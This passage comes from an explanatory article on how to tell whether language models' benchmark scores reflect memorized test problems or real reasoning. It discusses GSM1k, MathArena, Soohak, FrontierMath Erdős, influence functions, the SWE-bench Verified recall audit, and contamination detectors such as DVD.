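The official answer is still 5, so a model that recognizes the pattern of the original problem is marked correct, while one that reads the new question carefully may be marked wrong. One example can't show how common such errors are, but a few among 130 problems would be enough to produce a drop of 2 or 3 points.

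Kirtane and colleagues also chose this style of rewording after a trial on a single problem, where the best models did worst on this style. This choice slightly biases the study towards finding drops in performance.

### What a stable score leaves open

Published results of this kind for 2026 models appear to be scarce. The LessWrong test suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 loses little or no accuracy when a truly irrelevant clause is added to a school problem. There seems to be no comparable figure for changes that make the usual method fail. The gaps of around 15 points on MATH-Perturb's hard versions come from models that are now almost two years old, so they aren't reliable estimates for current models. The gap may now be smaller if stronger models check conditions better, or larger on harder problems if their conditions are harder to check.

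When a model scores near the maximum, a stable score after rewording is weak evidence about whether it memorized the test problems. GPT-5 solved almost every reworded problem, so its score on the originals could be only slightly higher, even if it had memorized a large share of them. The rewordings also left the answers unchanged, so GPT-5 might have answered reworded problems correctly by recalling the original answers.

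Changing the numbers rules out that possibility, but a developer may have trained the model on problems generated from the same templates. Anyone can download the GSM-Symbolic questions, and a similar generator is easy to write. Enough practice on random divisors, including pairs with common factors, would teach a model a correct procedure for the counting template, but not necessarily the technique behind it.

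Training on generated questions doesn't always improve accuracy, even on closely related ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, generated from 50 templates that weren't in the test. Its accuracy rose slightly on other questions with one added clause but fell on questions with two.

Hard versions lose their value in the same way. Once MATH-Perturb is public, a model can train on its solved round-table problem with a fixed speaking order, and a later model may get 1/36 without accounting for the changed condition. A tester can alter the problem again, but each new version stays close to a problem that the model may have trained on.

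## Testing on newly written and unsolved problems

Testers can use a problem written after the model's training data ended, rather than start from a published one. Suppose a contest sets the 3-and-5 counting question in March 2026, and a model's training data ends in December 2025. The model can't have trained on the contest paper, the official solution or any discussion of either.

A model tested on problems written after its training data was collected can't have seen the test itself, but it may have trained on older problems with the same template, such as the one on GMAT Club about 12 and 13. It may even have trained on the same question, if a tutor happened to write it years earlier. How much these near-duplicates help depends on where the new problems come from, since some authors try to match old problems and others try to avoid them.

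### A new benchmark made to match an old one

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems meant to match GSM8K as closely as possible. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the scores are dated, but the design is still useful. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps, without help from a language model. Someone else then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

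In a GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). In a GSM1k problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the question is what price per share he should sell at ($40 + $24/6 = $44).

People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, but this was too few people to rule out a small difference in difficulty in either direction. Two early models that hadn't trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, though such weak models may solve too few problems for a small difference to show.

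The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. (The first version of the study, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2024, gave drops of up to 13%.)

To see whether memorized test questions explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the text of GSM8K:

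L = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each piece of text given the pieces before it, and c is the number of characters. A model that has trained on a text usually assigns it a higher probability. Models with a higher L tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (0.32 in the first version). The abstract calls 0.36 a squared correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6. But Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.29, which fits a correlation of 0.36 better. If the correlation is 0.36, the link is weak, since 0.36² is only about 0.13.

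One exception was Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which had one of the largest drops even though it gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that scores steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on correct solution steps without the questions. The Llemma models were also exceptions, because they lost almost nothing on the new set even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems and they gave the benchmark's text a high probability. Leaked questions therefore don't always inflate a score, and they aren't the only possible cause of an inflated one.

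Even the models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models can reason, though less well than their benchmark scores imply.

That conclusion holds if "reason" means solving new school problems of a familiar kind. The problem writers worked from GSM8K examples and kept to basic arithmetic, so many of their problems probably share a template with problems on the web. Phi-2 could not have solved the new problems by recalling stored answers to them, but it could have used procedures it had learned for common templates.

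The strongest models' scores may have stayed stable because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone. As with altered problems, though, a stable score near the maximum doesn't show that a model memorized nothing.

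Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, so a tester can't assume that a model trained after that date wasn't trained on it.

### Splitting problems by release date

A benchmark that keeps adding problems, as *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does for programming, lets testers score a model separately on problems released before and after its training data ended. If the score falls at that point, the model may have trained on the earlier problems, though the later ones may also just be harder. *LiveCodeBench* reports that such live evaluation can detect contamination.

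Comparing models whose training data ends at different times helps to separate the two explanations. The scores below are invented.

| Problems released | Model A, data to June 2025 | Model B, data to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 60% | 62% |
| July to December 2025 | 45% | 61% |
| January to June 2026 | 38% | 45% |

Between the first two periods, model A falls by 15 points and model B by only 1. The problems can't have become much harder, so A probably fell because it hadn't trained on the second period's problems. Between the last two periods, B falls by 16 points. A falls by 7, although it trained on neither set, which suggests that the newest problems are harder. Subtracting those 7 points leaves about 9 points of B's fall to be explained by its exposure to the earlier problems in training.

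A fall like this doesn't show what the model had learned from the earlier problems. It might have trained on copies, solution write-ups, or variants that people made after the contest. The comparison also doesn't detect older near-duplicates, which matter more to the dispute over templates. Suppose a contest in 2015 used the same template as two new problems, one from May 2025 and one from August 2025. If Model A trained on the 2015 problem, that would help it equally with both, so its score wouldn't fall. A steady score across the cutoff is good evidence against leaks of recent problems, but the model could still rely heavily on familiar templates.

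### New contest problems with old relatives

MathArena tests models within a few hours or days of each contest, before anyone could plausibly have trained a model on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. To adjust for difficulty, they used human results and assumed that a model matching a certain rank of contestant in one year should match the same rank in the other. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The 2024 problems had been online for longer, so leaks are the obvious explanation. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent student tournament.

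Like the date split, this comparison can miss the effect of similar older problems, because they could have helped in both years. Balunovic and colleagues therefore searched the web for problems similar to the new ones. Besides the eight AIME problems mentioned earlier, one of the 30 HMMT problems had a similar version online.

"Similar" covers quite different relationships. The Quora question listed for AIME Problem 1 asks in which bases b the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since

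9b + 7 = 9 × (b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 has to divide 56. For a base above 9, that leaves b + 7 = 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49. The page listed for Problem 17 asks when n + 3 divides n² + 27. Since n² + 27 = (n + 3)(n − 3) + 36, n + 3 has to divide 36. The two questions have different templates, but both yield to the technique of dividing and looking at the remainder. A model that had trained on many such pages would be well prepared for either contest problem, even without the particular page on the list.

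MathArena kept all nine problems in its scores because most were among the easier ones and, in Balunovic and colleagues' judgment, didn't affect the overall results. The scores mostly support this. OpenAI's o1, which came out before both contests, averaged 81.7% on AIME 2025, or 24.5 of the 30 problems. Even if it solved all eight problems with known relatives only because of those relatives, it still solved 16.5 of the other 22, or 75%. The search may have missed some relatives, and it wasn't designed to find problems that share only a technique.

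The small number of problems is another limitation. The published margin of error for o1 is about 7 points, but it was calculated as if the four attempts at each problem were independent. A model tends to get the same problem right or wrong repeatedly, so its score on another 30 AIME problems could differ by more than that.

New contests also stop being new as models are trained on later data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses AIME 2025 and says that it reduces the risk of contamination for models whose training data ends before the contest. A model with later training data may have seen the published problems and solutions. The paper also uses problems from the February 2026 HMMT, which are new to more models.

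### Problems chosen to be unlike published ones

Contest organizers want original problems, but the problems also have to suit the students who take part. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had more freedom in choosing problems for *Soohak*. With funding from the South Korean government, they collected problems from 105 mathematicians and students, and paid $36 to $3,623 for each accepted problem that came through their own submission system. The team required contributors to that system to sign a statement that they had written the problem themselves without AI, and told them not to paste it into a public chatbot. It banned people who submitted questions written by a language model.

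The larger part, Soohak-Mini, has 702 problems from olympiad to early graduate level. The Challenge part has 340 problems at graduate level or close to research. Challenge contributors said that in 2025 they could still turn a single specialist paper into a hard problem. As models became better at finding and using such papers, they increasingly had to combine ideas from several papers.

One Challenge problem is to determine how complicated a four-dimensional space must be for a particular three-dimensional shape, Σ(3,5,49), to fit smoothly inside it. Its author says that combining published results probably won't yield the exact value. The author expects a solver to strengthen a known proof of a related fact about the same shape, in a way that, as far as the author knows, nobody has published. So even for this problem, published work gives the solver a starting point.

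The table gives average accuracy over three attempts, in percent. "Open" models are those that anyone can download.

| Model | Soohak-Mini | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | 10.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 (open) | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 61.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 56.2 | 8.0 |

The best open model is 6 points behind the best closed one on Soohak-Mini and 16.5 points behind on Challenge. Son and colleagues say this suggests that open models "transfer less reliably to unpublished and research-adjacent mathematics". Less training on specialist topics could produce such a gap, because it is hard for a model to apply a technique to a new problem when that technique was rare in its training data.

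The way they selected problems could also make closed models look better than open ones. A problem from their own submission system entered the Challenge part only if a panel of large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, had failed to solve it, but no closed model had to fail. Suppose an open and a closed model each solve 50 of 100 candidate problems, 30 of them the same. Removing everything the open model solved leaves 50 problems. The closed model solves 20 of those and the open model none, although they did equally well on the original 100.

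Kimi isn't among the panel models that Son and colleagues name, so its score may be a fairer guide. It beat Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, which casts doubt on a simple division between open and closed models. Computation at test time also matters. GPT-OSS-120B solved 18.5% of Challenge problems at least once in three attempts, and 29.7% with more reasoning effort and room for five times as much text. Its training data didn't change, so missing knowledge can't explain why it first failed the additional problems it went on to solve.

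Son and colleagues also kept 99 faulty submissions, which contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no single answer. On these, a model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. This tests for the weakness that MATH-Perturb exposed, in which a model applies a procedure without checking its conditions. The best average score was 49.5%, from the open model GLM-5, which solved only 9.6% of the Challenge problems. Finding a method and noticing a flaw in the question seem to be partly separate skills, or at least skills that developers train separately.

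In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems that came up in their own research and that they have already solved, with short proofs they have never published or posted online (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each problem is therefore known to have a solution, and an AI system cannot have copied the proof. In the second round, in June 2026, thirty expert referees assessed 39 proofs that four AI systems had produced for ten problems, without knowing which system had written each one.

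The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven of the ten problems, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The count is uncertain because it was debatable whether the corrections some proofs needed were minor. The system used ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which could consult a group of other models when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. With only ten problems, neither score is strong evidence of how the systems would do on another set.

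Even when a problem's proof is unpublished, similar proofs can be in the literature. Howlett reports that the models were especially good at finding obscure references and at trying well-worn techniques on new questions. In one case, a system carried through a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Definitions of contamination that focus on copied or reworded test items don't cover this behavior, which is much like that of a well-read and very patient mathematician. But solving a First Proof problem therefore doesn't require a new method, and anyone claiming that a model invents methods needs to examine its proofs.

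### Problems that nobody has solved

Open problems have no known solution that could have leaked. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs several benchmarks, released a set of 68 open conjectures in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a program can check the result without an answer key.

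Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, each allowed one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

A problem is "open" if nobody is known to have solved it, but a solution could already be in a paper that specialists overlooked, or follow quickly from a theorem in another field. This is a serious concern for obscure problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say that AI systems had earlier solved many forgotten Erdős problems by making straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Such a solution is less likely to exist for the 68, because mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades.

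The repeated attempts provide some further evidence against recall. Astra proved one conjecture four times and disproved another six times, and on a first inspection each group contains three distinct arguments. A model that had memorized one hidden proof would more likely have reproduced that proof each time. The two disproofs of a third conjecture appear to be essentially the same, so they don't provide this evidence.

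It is harder to judge whether the techniques were new. One example is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, which is about graphs, or sets of points, some joined by lines. It states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected graph without loops.

Astra's proof considers all orderings of the graph's n points. For each ordering, it counts the later points that are joined to the first one, and it adds up these counts. If the graph has m lines, the total is exactly 2m × (n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the number of ways to order the remaining points. A second argument shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, the same total is at most (k − 2) × n!. Together these give

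2m × (n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) × n!, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain every such tree. Counting one quantity in two ways is a standard technique taught in first courses on combinatorics, but nobody had managed to choose this quantity and prove the second bound in over sixty years. The model must have seen the general technique many times, but it can't have learned these two steps from a known solution.

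Adamczewski and Bloom place such cases on a spectrum from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques in ways that can count as real research. They warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts may need a long time to work out how much of a proof is new. If a problem is open, the model can't have reproduced a published solution, but its solution could still lie anywhere on the rest of the spectrum.

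A failure on these problems is much less informative than a success. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. So a score of 3% doesn't imply that a model's results on ordinary benchmarks come from memory.

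Open problems may also be solved after they are chosen for a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had been solved by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. This doesn't affect the published scores, because the training data of every model tested so far ends before any of the solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest.

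Testing on unsolved problems keeps known solutions out of the test, but a model may still have learned the methods it needs from published proofs of related problems. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks a single insight could settle all seven, though that would be very surprising. If someone published that insight in a proof of one of them, a later model could learn it there and use it on the other six. Those six would have been unsolved until then, and most people would call the model's success legitimate learning, but it would have had help that earlier models did not.

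## What a model draws on when it answers

If a later model solved the other six Sidon problems, its score would be the same whether it had used the published insight or found its own. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence of where an answer came from. They have looked for it by giving a model solved problems to see how it uses them, tracing answers back to training documents, and checking for details that a model could only have memorized.

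### A solved problem in the prompt

The prompt is the text a model reads before it answers. Researchers can put a solved problem there and check whether accuracy on a related problem rises. They then know exactly what help the model had, whereas outsiders almost never know what help it got from training.

In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) tested whether a memory of past problems, stored in the version-control program git, makes a model more accurate. They took 200 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH and gave two Qwen2.5 models one worked example before each problem. Without an example, the smaller model solved 53 to 55% of the problems and the larger one 58 to 61%. The table shows the change in accuracy with an example, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

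| Worked example | Mean cosine similarity | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test problem itself | 1.00 | +12.0 (6.0 to 18.0) | +28.5 (22.0 to 35.0) |
| A paraphrase of it | 0.95 | +13.5 (7.0 to 20.0) | +22.5 (16.5 to 29.0) |
| Same method, new numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 (−9.7 to 1.5) | −3.6 (−8.7 to 1.5) |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 (−7.5 to 2.5) | +0.5 (−5.0 to 6.0) |
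| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 (−7.0 to 2.0) | +1.0 (−4.0 to 6.0) |

In the counting example, a solved paraphrase would help with the question about 3 and 5, but a solved version with 4 and 7 wouldn't. Shekar and colleagues conclude that "the model is finding the answer rather than learning the method". Their main evidence is the third row, where the benefit disappeared. In 187 of that row's 196 pairs for the smaller model, the example's answer was wrong for the test problem. The row's intervals also rule out a gain of more than 1.5 points for either model.

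The conclusion goes further than the data. With the test problem and its full solution in the prompt, the smaller model still got only 65% right and the larger one 86%, so the models didn't reliably copy even a solution they were given. Also, an example can't teach a method that the model already has. The methods in MATH are standard, and models like these have trained on a great deal of mathematics, so many of their failures may have been slips in applying methods they knew. In another of the study's experiments, taking the most common of five answers raised the smaller model's score on MATH-500 by 3.4 points, which suggests that at least some failures were slips. A fairer test of whether models learn methods from examples would use problems that require methods the model lacks.

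Shekar and colleagues also propose a similarity threshold of about 0.8, above which memory helps. But all the examples well above it contained the right answer, and nearly all of those below it didn't, so the experiment can't show whether the similarity or the answer mattered. The 4-and-7 question is so close to the 3-and-5 question that it might well score above 0.8, but it doesn't contain the answer 401.

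In Huang and colleagues' experiment, seeing the solved original did help a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a good deal on the simple versions. Their pairs were closer in wording, because each altered problem started from the original text. Shekar and colleagues tested no frontier models, so their finding is best read as applying to two mid-sized models on familiar mathematics.

### Why programming problems gave a different answer

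An older experiment on programming supports the opposite reading. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, tested models on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students. GPT-4 solved 8.7% by itself. When the prompt included two other contest problems, each with an explanation and working code, it solved 14.3%. GPT-3.5 rose from 0.6% to 5.5%. A textbook chapter raised GPT-4's score only to 10.3%.

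Shi and colleagues considered whether the extra problems helped only by prompting the model to recall the test problem's own published solution. If so, the problem descriptions alone should have worked nearly as well. When they removed the explanations and code, the model kept only 3.18% of its peak performance, which they take as a sign that it was using the reasoning in the neighbouring solutions.

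Taken literally, though, 3.18% of a 14.3% score is less than half a percent, far below the 8.7% that GPT-4 scored with nothing added. Either the unsolved problems badly distracted the model or the figure measures something else, such as the share of the gain that survived. The result suggests that the solutions mattered but doesn't show what the model took from them.

In one of their examples, the test problem and its neighbour both call for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network. GPT-4's first program had several small bugs. With the neighbour in the prompt, GPT-4 solved the test problem by copying the structure of the neighbour's working code and adapting the procedure, since the two problems had different answers.

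This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The answer to a MATH problem is usually a number or a short expression, so a neighbour's answer is useless, whereas large parts of a neighbour's program may work unchanged in a programming problem. Another difference is that Shekar and colleagues tried to rule out copying from the prompt, while Shi and colleagues tried to rule out recall of the test problem from training. GPT-4 also had much more room to improve, since it failed over 90% of the problems, while the Qwen models already solved more than half of theirs.

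The contest occasionally reuses a setting, and a third of the newly solved problems had at least one neighbour with the same setting, though Shi and colleagues say that the algorithms differ greatly. GPT-4's original score of 8.7% may also partly reflect recall. No model solved any of 36 problems released after its training data ended, where a rate of 8.7% would have given about three. The contest gets harder every year, so recall is only one possible explanation for the drop.

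Whichever reading is right, putting a problem in a prompt is only an analogy for training on it. A model can refer back to the prompt at every step of its answer. A training document has only slightly changed the model's weights, as millions of others have, and the model must recall anything useful without seeing the text. Copying is therefore easier from a prompt, though learning a method may be easier from training, which can supply thousands of examples where these experiments supplied one or two. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains on unseen murder mysteries after training on duplicates of other mysteries, so a null result for one 4-and-7 example in a prompt is weak evidence about training on many of them.

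### Tracing an answer to training documents

To study training itself, researchers would like to know which documents made a particular answer more likely. Retraining the model without each document would measure this counterfactual influence, but for a large model it costs far too much. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate it from the finished model:

1. Take the model's answer. For each of the model's internal numbers, calculate whether raising it slightly would make this answer more or less likely. The resulting list is the answer's gradient.
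2. Do the same for a training document. Its gradient lists the changes that further training on the document would push for.
3. Compare the lists. If the document pushes in the direction that favours the answer, giving it more weight in training should have made the answer more likely.
4. Correct for resistance. The rest of the training data holds some internal numbers firmly in place and leaves others loose, so the same push moves them by different amounts.
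5. Repeat for every document in the search and rank the results.

For a question q, an answer a and a document z, this amounts to

influence(z → a) ≈ ∇log p(a | q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

where ∇ stands for a gradient, p for the probability that the model assigns, and H for a table recording how firmly the training data holds the internal numbers in place.

Suppose a toy model has two internal numbers, and the gradient is (2, 1) for an answer, (1, 0) for document A and (0, 3) for document B. Multiplying each document's gradient by the answer's, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 2 for A and 3 for B, so B seems to matter more. But if the training data constrains the second number four times as strongly as the first, B's score is divided by four, which puts it at 3/4, below A's 2. For a real model with 7 billion internal numbers, H, the matrix that describes these constraints, would have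 about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare answers to factual questions with answers to reasoning questions. The factual answers drew on documents that contained the answer, while the reasoning answers drew on documents that showed a procedure for reaching the answer.

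If a model recalled the answer in the counting example, it would draw on documents that contain the question and its answer, 401. If it used a procedure, it would draw on worked solutions to other problems, and these would be largely the same whether the question was about 3 and 5 or about 4 and 7. The finding of Ruis and colleagues is good evidence against the crudest account of reasoning, that a model recalls every right answer it gives.

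It doesn't settle the dispute about templates. The GMAT Club solution for 12 and 13 and a textbook chapter on inclusion-exclusion both show a procedure. A model that had learned only to multiply the divisors could draw heavily on the GMAT Club solution, and its answers would still count as procedural. Distinguishing a procedure for one template from a general technique would require comparing the influential documents with the test problem, template by template.

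Influence functions handle near-duplicates poorly, as does retraining without a single document. Once a model has learned a text very well, further training on that text would barely change the model, so the text's gradient is small. A paraphrase that the model has learned thoroughly from many copies could therefore rank low in influence.

### Counting what usually comes next

A simpler way to link answers to training data is to count word sequences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, did this for OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. For each token in an answer, they took the 20 candidates that the model rated most likely. They then counted how often each candidate followed the preceding words in the training text, and calculated

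local score = ρ(the model's probabilities, the training frequencies)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the candidates in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Two similar scores measure links with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer.

In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appears in a list of nine items. The correct count was 6, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". "Appearing 5" is common in the training text. The wrong token had a local score of 0.81, while the score for its link with the question was 0.03. The model seems to have written a familiar phrase instead of the result of a count.

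Across four tasks, the local score was the highest of the three scores for up to 67% of the wrong tokens. The scores were higher on harder tasks and rarer kinds of question. Accuracy on school word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when Li and colleagues rewrote the problems with longer numbers, decimals or binary notation. The drop can't be attributed to memorization alone, because arithmetic with long binary numbers is harder as well as rarer.

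A high score doesn't prove recall either. After "3 + 5 =", the token 8 is both correct and the most frequent continuation in any large body of text, so a model that can add and a model that follows frequencies would both rate it highest. The method is most informative when the frequent continuation is wrong, as with the fruit. Even then, it identifies habits of phrasing, not exposure to a particular test problem.

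### Details that no technique could produce

Suppose the published answer key for the counting question had a misprint, 410 instead of 401. A model that answers 410 has very probably seen the key, because no correct calculation leads there. The clearest evidence of recall is a match with the test on arbitrary details like this one, which nobody could work out.

Tests in software benchmarks can depend on arbitrary names. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a report of a fault in a real program, and hidden tests check whether the model's code change fixes it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. In 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, the tests or descriptions had serious flaws. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`,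 a name that the task never mentions, so a programmer who repaired the fault correctly but gave the function another name would fail.

Flawed tests of this kind accidentally detect recall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter of that name and suggested that the web framework Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, and the model could hardly have derived the name from the bug.

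The detail probably came from Django's release notes, and a human programmer who knew Django 4.1 would have had the same advantage. The detail proves that the model had learned facts about the later version of Django, but not that anyone trained it on SWE-bench tasks. Knowing those facts is still a leak, because the test is meant to start from the earlier version.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task, trying different prompts to get them to reproduce what they remembered. GPT-5 had the real solution in front of it, so for each strong case another model checked that it hadn't given too much away. The published examples differ in how much they prove:

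- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It described the fault, in which Django accepts usernames that end in a line break, and gave the exact correction. The fix is easy to work out from the fault, but nobody can work out the fault from a number.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about not querying the database when the username is missing. It produced the real fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. A good programmer might have added that check unprompted, so this is weaker evidence.
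- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word, along with the lines below it. But the fix *deleted* those lines. They were in the older public version of the program, which any model taking the test gets to see. The quotation shows that Claude had trained on the program, and says less about whether it had seen the fix.

OpenAI concludes that all three models had trained on some of the problems and solutions, and that this exposure makes success more likely. It doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so readers can't use the audit to estimate how much the scores were inflated. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning there produced fewer and weaker signs of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

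### Asking for the answer without the problem

Security contests offer an even cleaner test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver analyses a program to find a secret string, the flag. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked models for the flag but gave them only the challenge's description, so they had no program to analyse.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 2 of 27 challenges (7.4%) from picoCTF, a contest for school students. No model gave an exact flag for any of 61 challenges from another collection, NYU-CTF. The study also reports partial matches, which reached 25.9% on picoCTF for both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, but a partial match needs to share only four consecutive characters with the flag. If a flag spells out a phrase related to the challenge, a sensible guess could match that many characters.

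Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges when it had the program available. Exact recall of the flag could account for at most 2 of those successes. Recall of the method could account for more, since people publish detailed solutions to these challenges, and asking a model for the flag wouldn't reveal that it had memorized the steps.

Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, then reran three models on challenges the models had already solved. On picoCTF, success fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF, it fell by 8 points for Opus 4.7 and by as much as 30 for GPT-5. If the drops measured memorized flags, we'd expect them to be larger on picoCTF, because NYU-CTF showed almost no flag recall.

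A simpler explanation is that models don't solve hard challenges every time. As with the knights-and-knaves puzzles, a model with a 70% chance of solving each challenge would, on a second run, fail about 30% of the challenges it had solved on the first, even if nothing changed. The study made one attempt per challenge, so the drops it measured combine the effect of the new wording with chance. Rerunning the unaltered challenges would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

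For benchmarks whose answers aren't secret strings, a tester can test for memorization by cutting a problem short and asking the model to continue it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) reported that Qwen2.5 could complete truncated MATH-500 problems. The strength of this evidence depends on what the model has to fill in. A model that reads "How many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by exactly one of" could well guess "3 and 5", because those are popular numbers. Several unusual numbers and the exact wording of the final question would be much harder to guess.

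This result makes other experiments with Qwen models harder to interpret. It strengthens the suspicion that practice worked partly by helping Wang and Heckel's models recall MATH-500 solutions. The Qwen2.5 models that Shekar and colleagues used may have had similar exposure to MATH, which would leave less for a worked example to add.

### Statistical traces of training

Most benchmark problems contain no arbitrary detail that a tester could ask the model to recall, and a model that trained on a paraphrase may not be able to recite the original. Some researchers therefore look for statistical traces of training. They usually report an AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training item than to a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

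Liang and colleagues designed the detector DVD to find variants of test problems, including versions with new numbers. It has the model answer a question 50 times with some randomness. For each answer, it adds up the model's log probabilities for the 20 least likely tokens and divides the sum by the answer's length. The score is the variance of these values across the 50 answers.

The idea is that a model that has trained on a variant will sometimes follow a remembered solution and sometimes wander off it, so its answers will differ more than those of a model that always works the problem out. If it follows the remembered solution in a share π of its answers, and the quantity averages μ₁ in those answers and μ₂ in the rest, then

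total variance = average variance within each group + π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

In an invented example with π = 0.5, μ₁ = −0.2, μ₂ = −0.6 and a variance of 0.01 within each group, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.05, five times the variance within either group.

Under the same formula, a thoroughly memorized problem could look clean. If the model follows the remembered solution every time, π is 1, the last term is zero and the variance is low again. A problem the model hasn't seen could also look contaminated if the model can approach it in two ways, one fluent and one awkward.

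To test DVD, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on GPT-4o-written variants of olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH) and graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA). DVD's AUC ranged from 0.667 to 0.771 across four sizes of Qwen2.5 model. Most older methods did much worse, and several fell below 0.5 on SuperGPQA. For the largest model on Omni-MATH, however, an older method scored higher than DVD (0.681 versus 0.667).

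An AUC of 0.75 means that a quarter of comparisons come out the wrong way round. That accuracy may be enough to suggest that a benchmark as a whole has a problem, given a comparable clean set, but not to conclude that a model has seen a particular question. Liang and colleagues add that scores aren't comparable between tasks without calibration, because open-ended questions produce more varied answers regardless of contamination. Even a correct detection might mean only that the model had practised on 4 and 7.

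### A test that misses known training items

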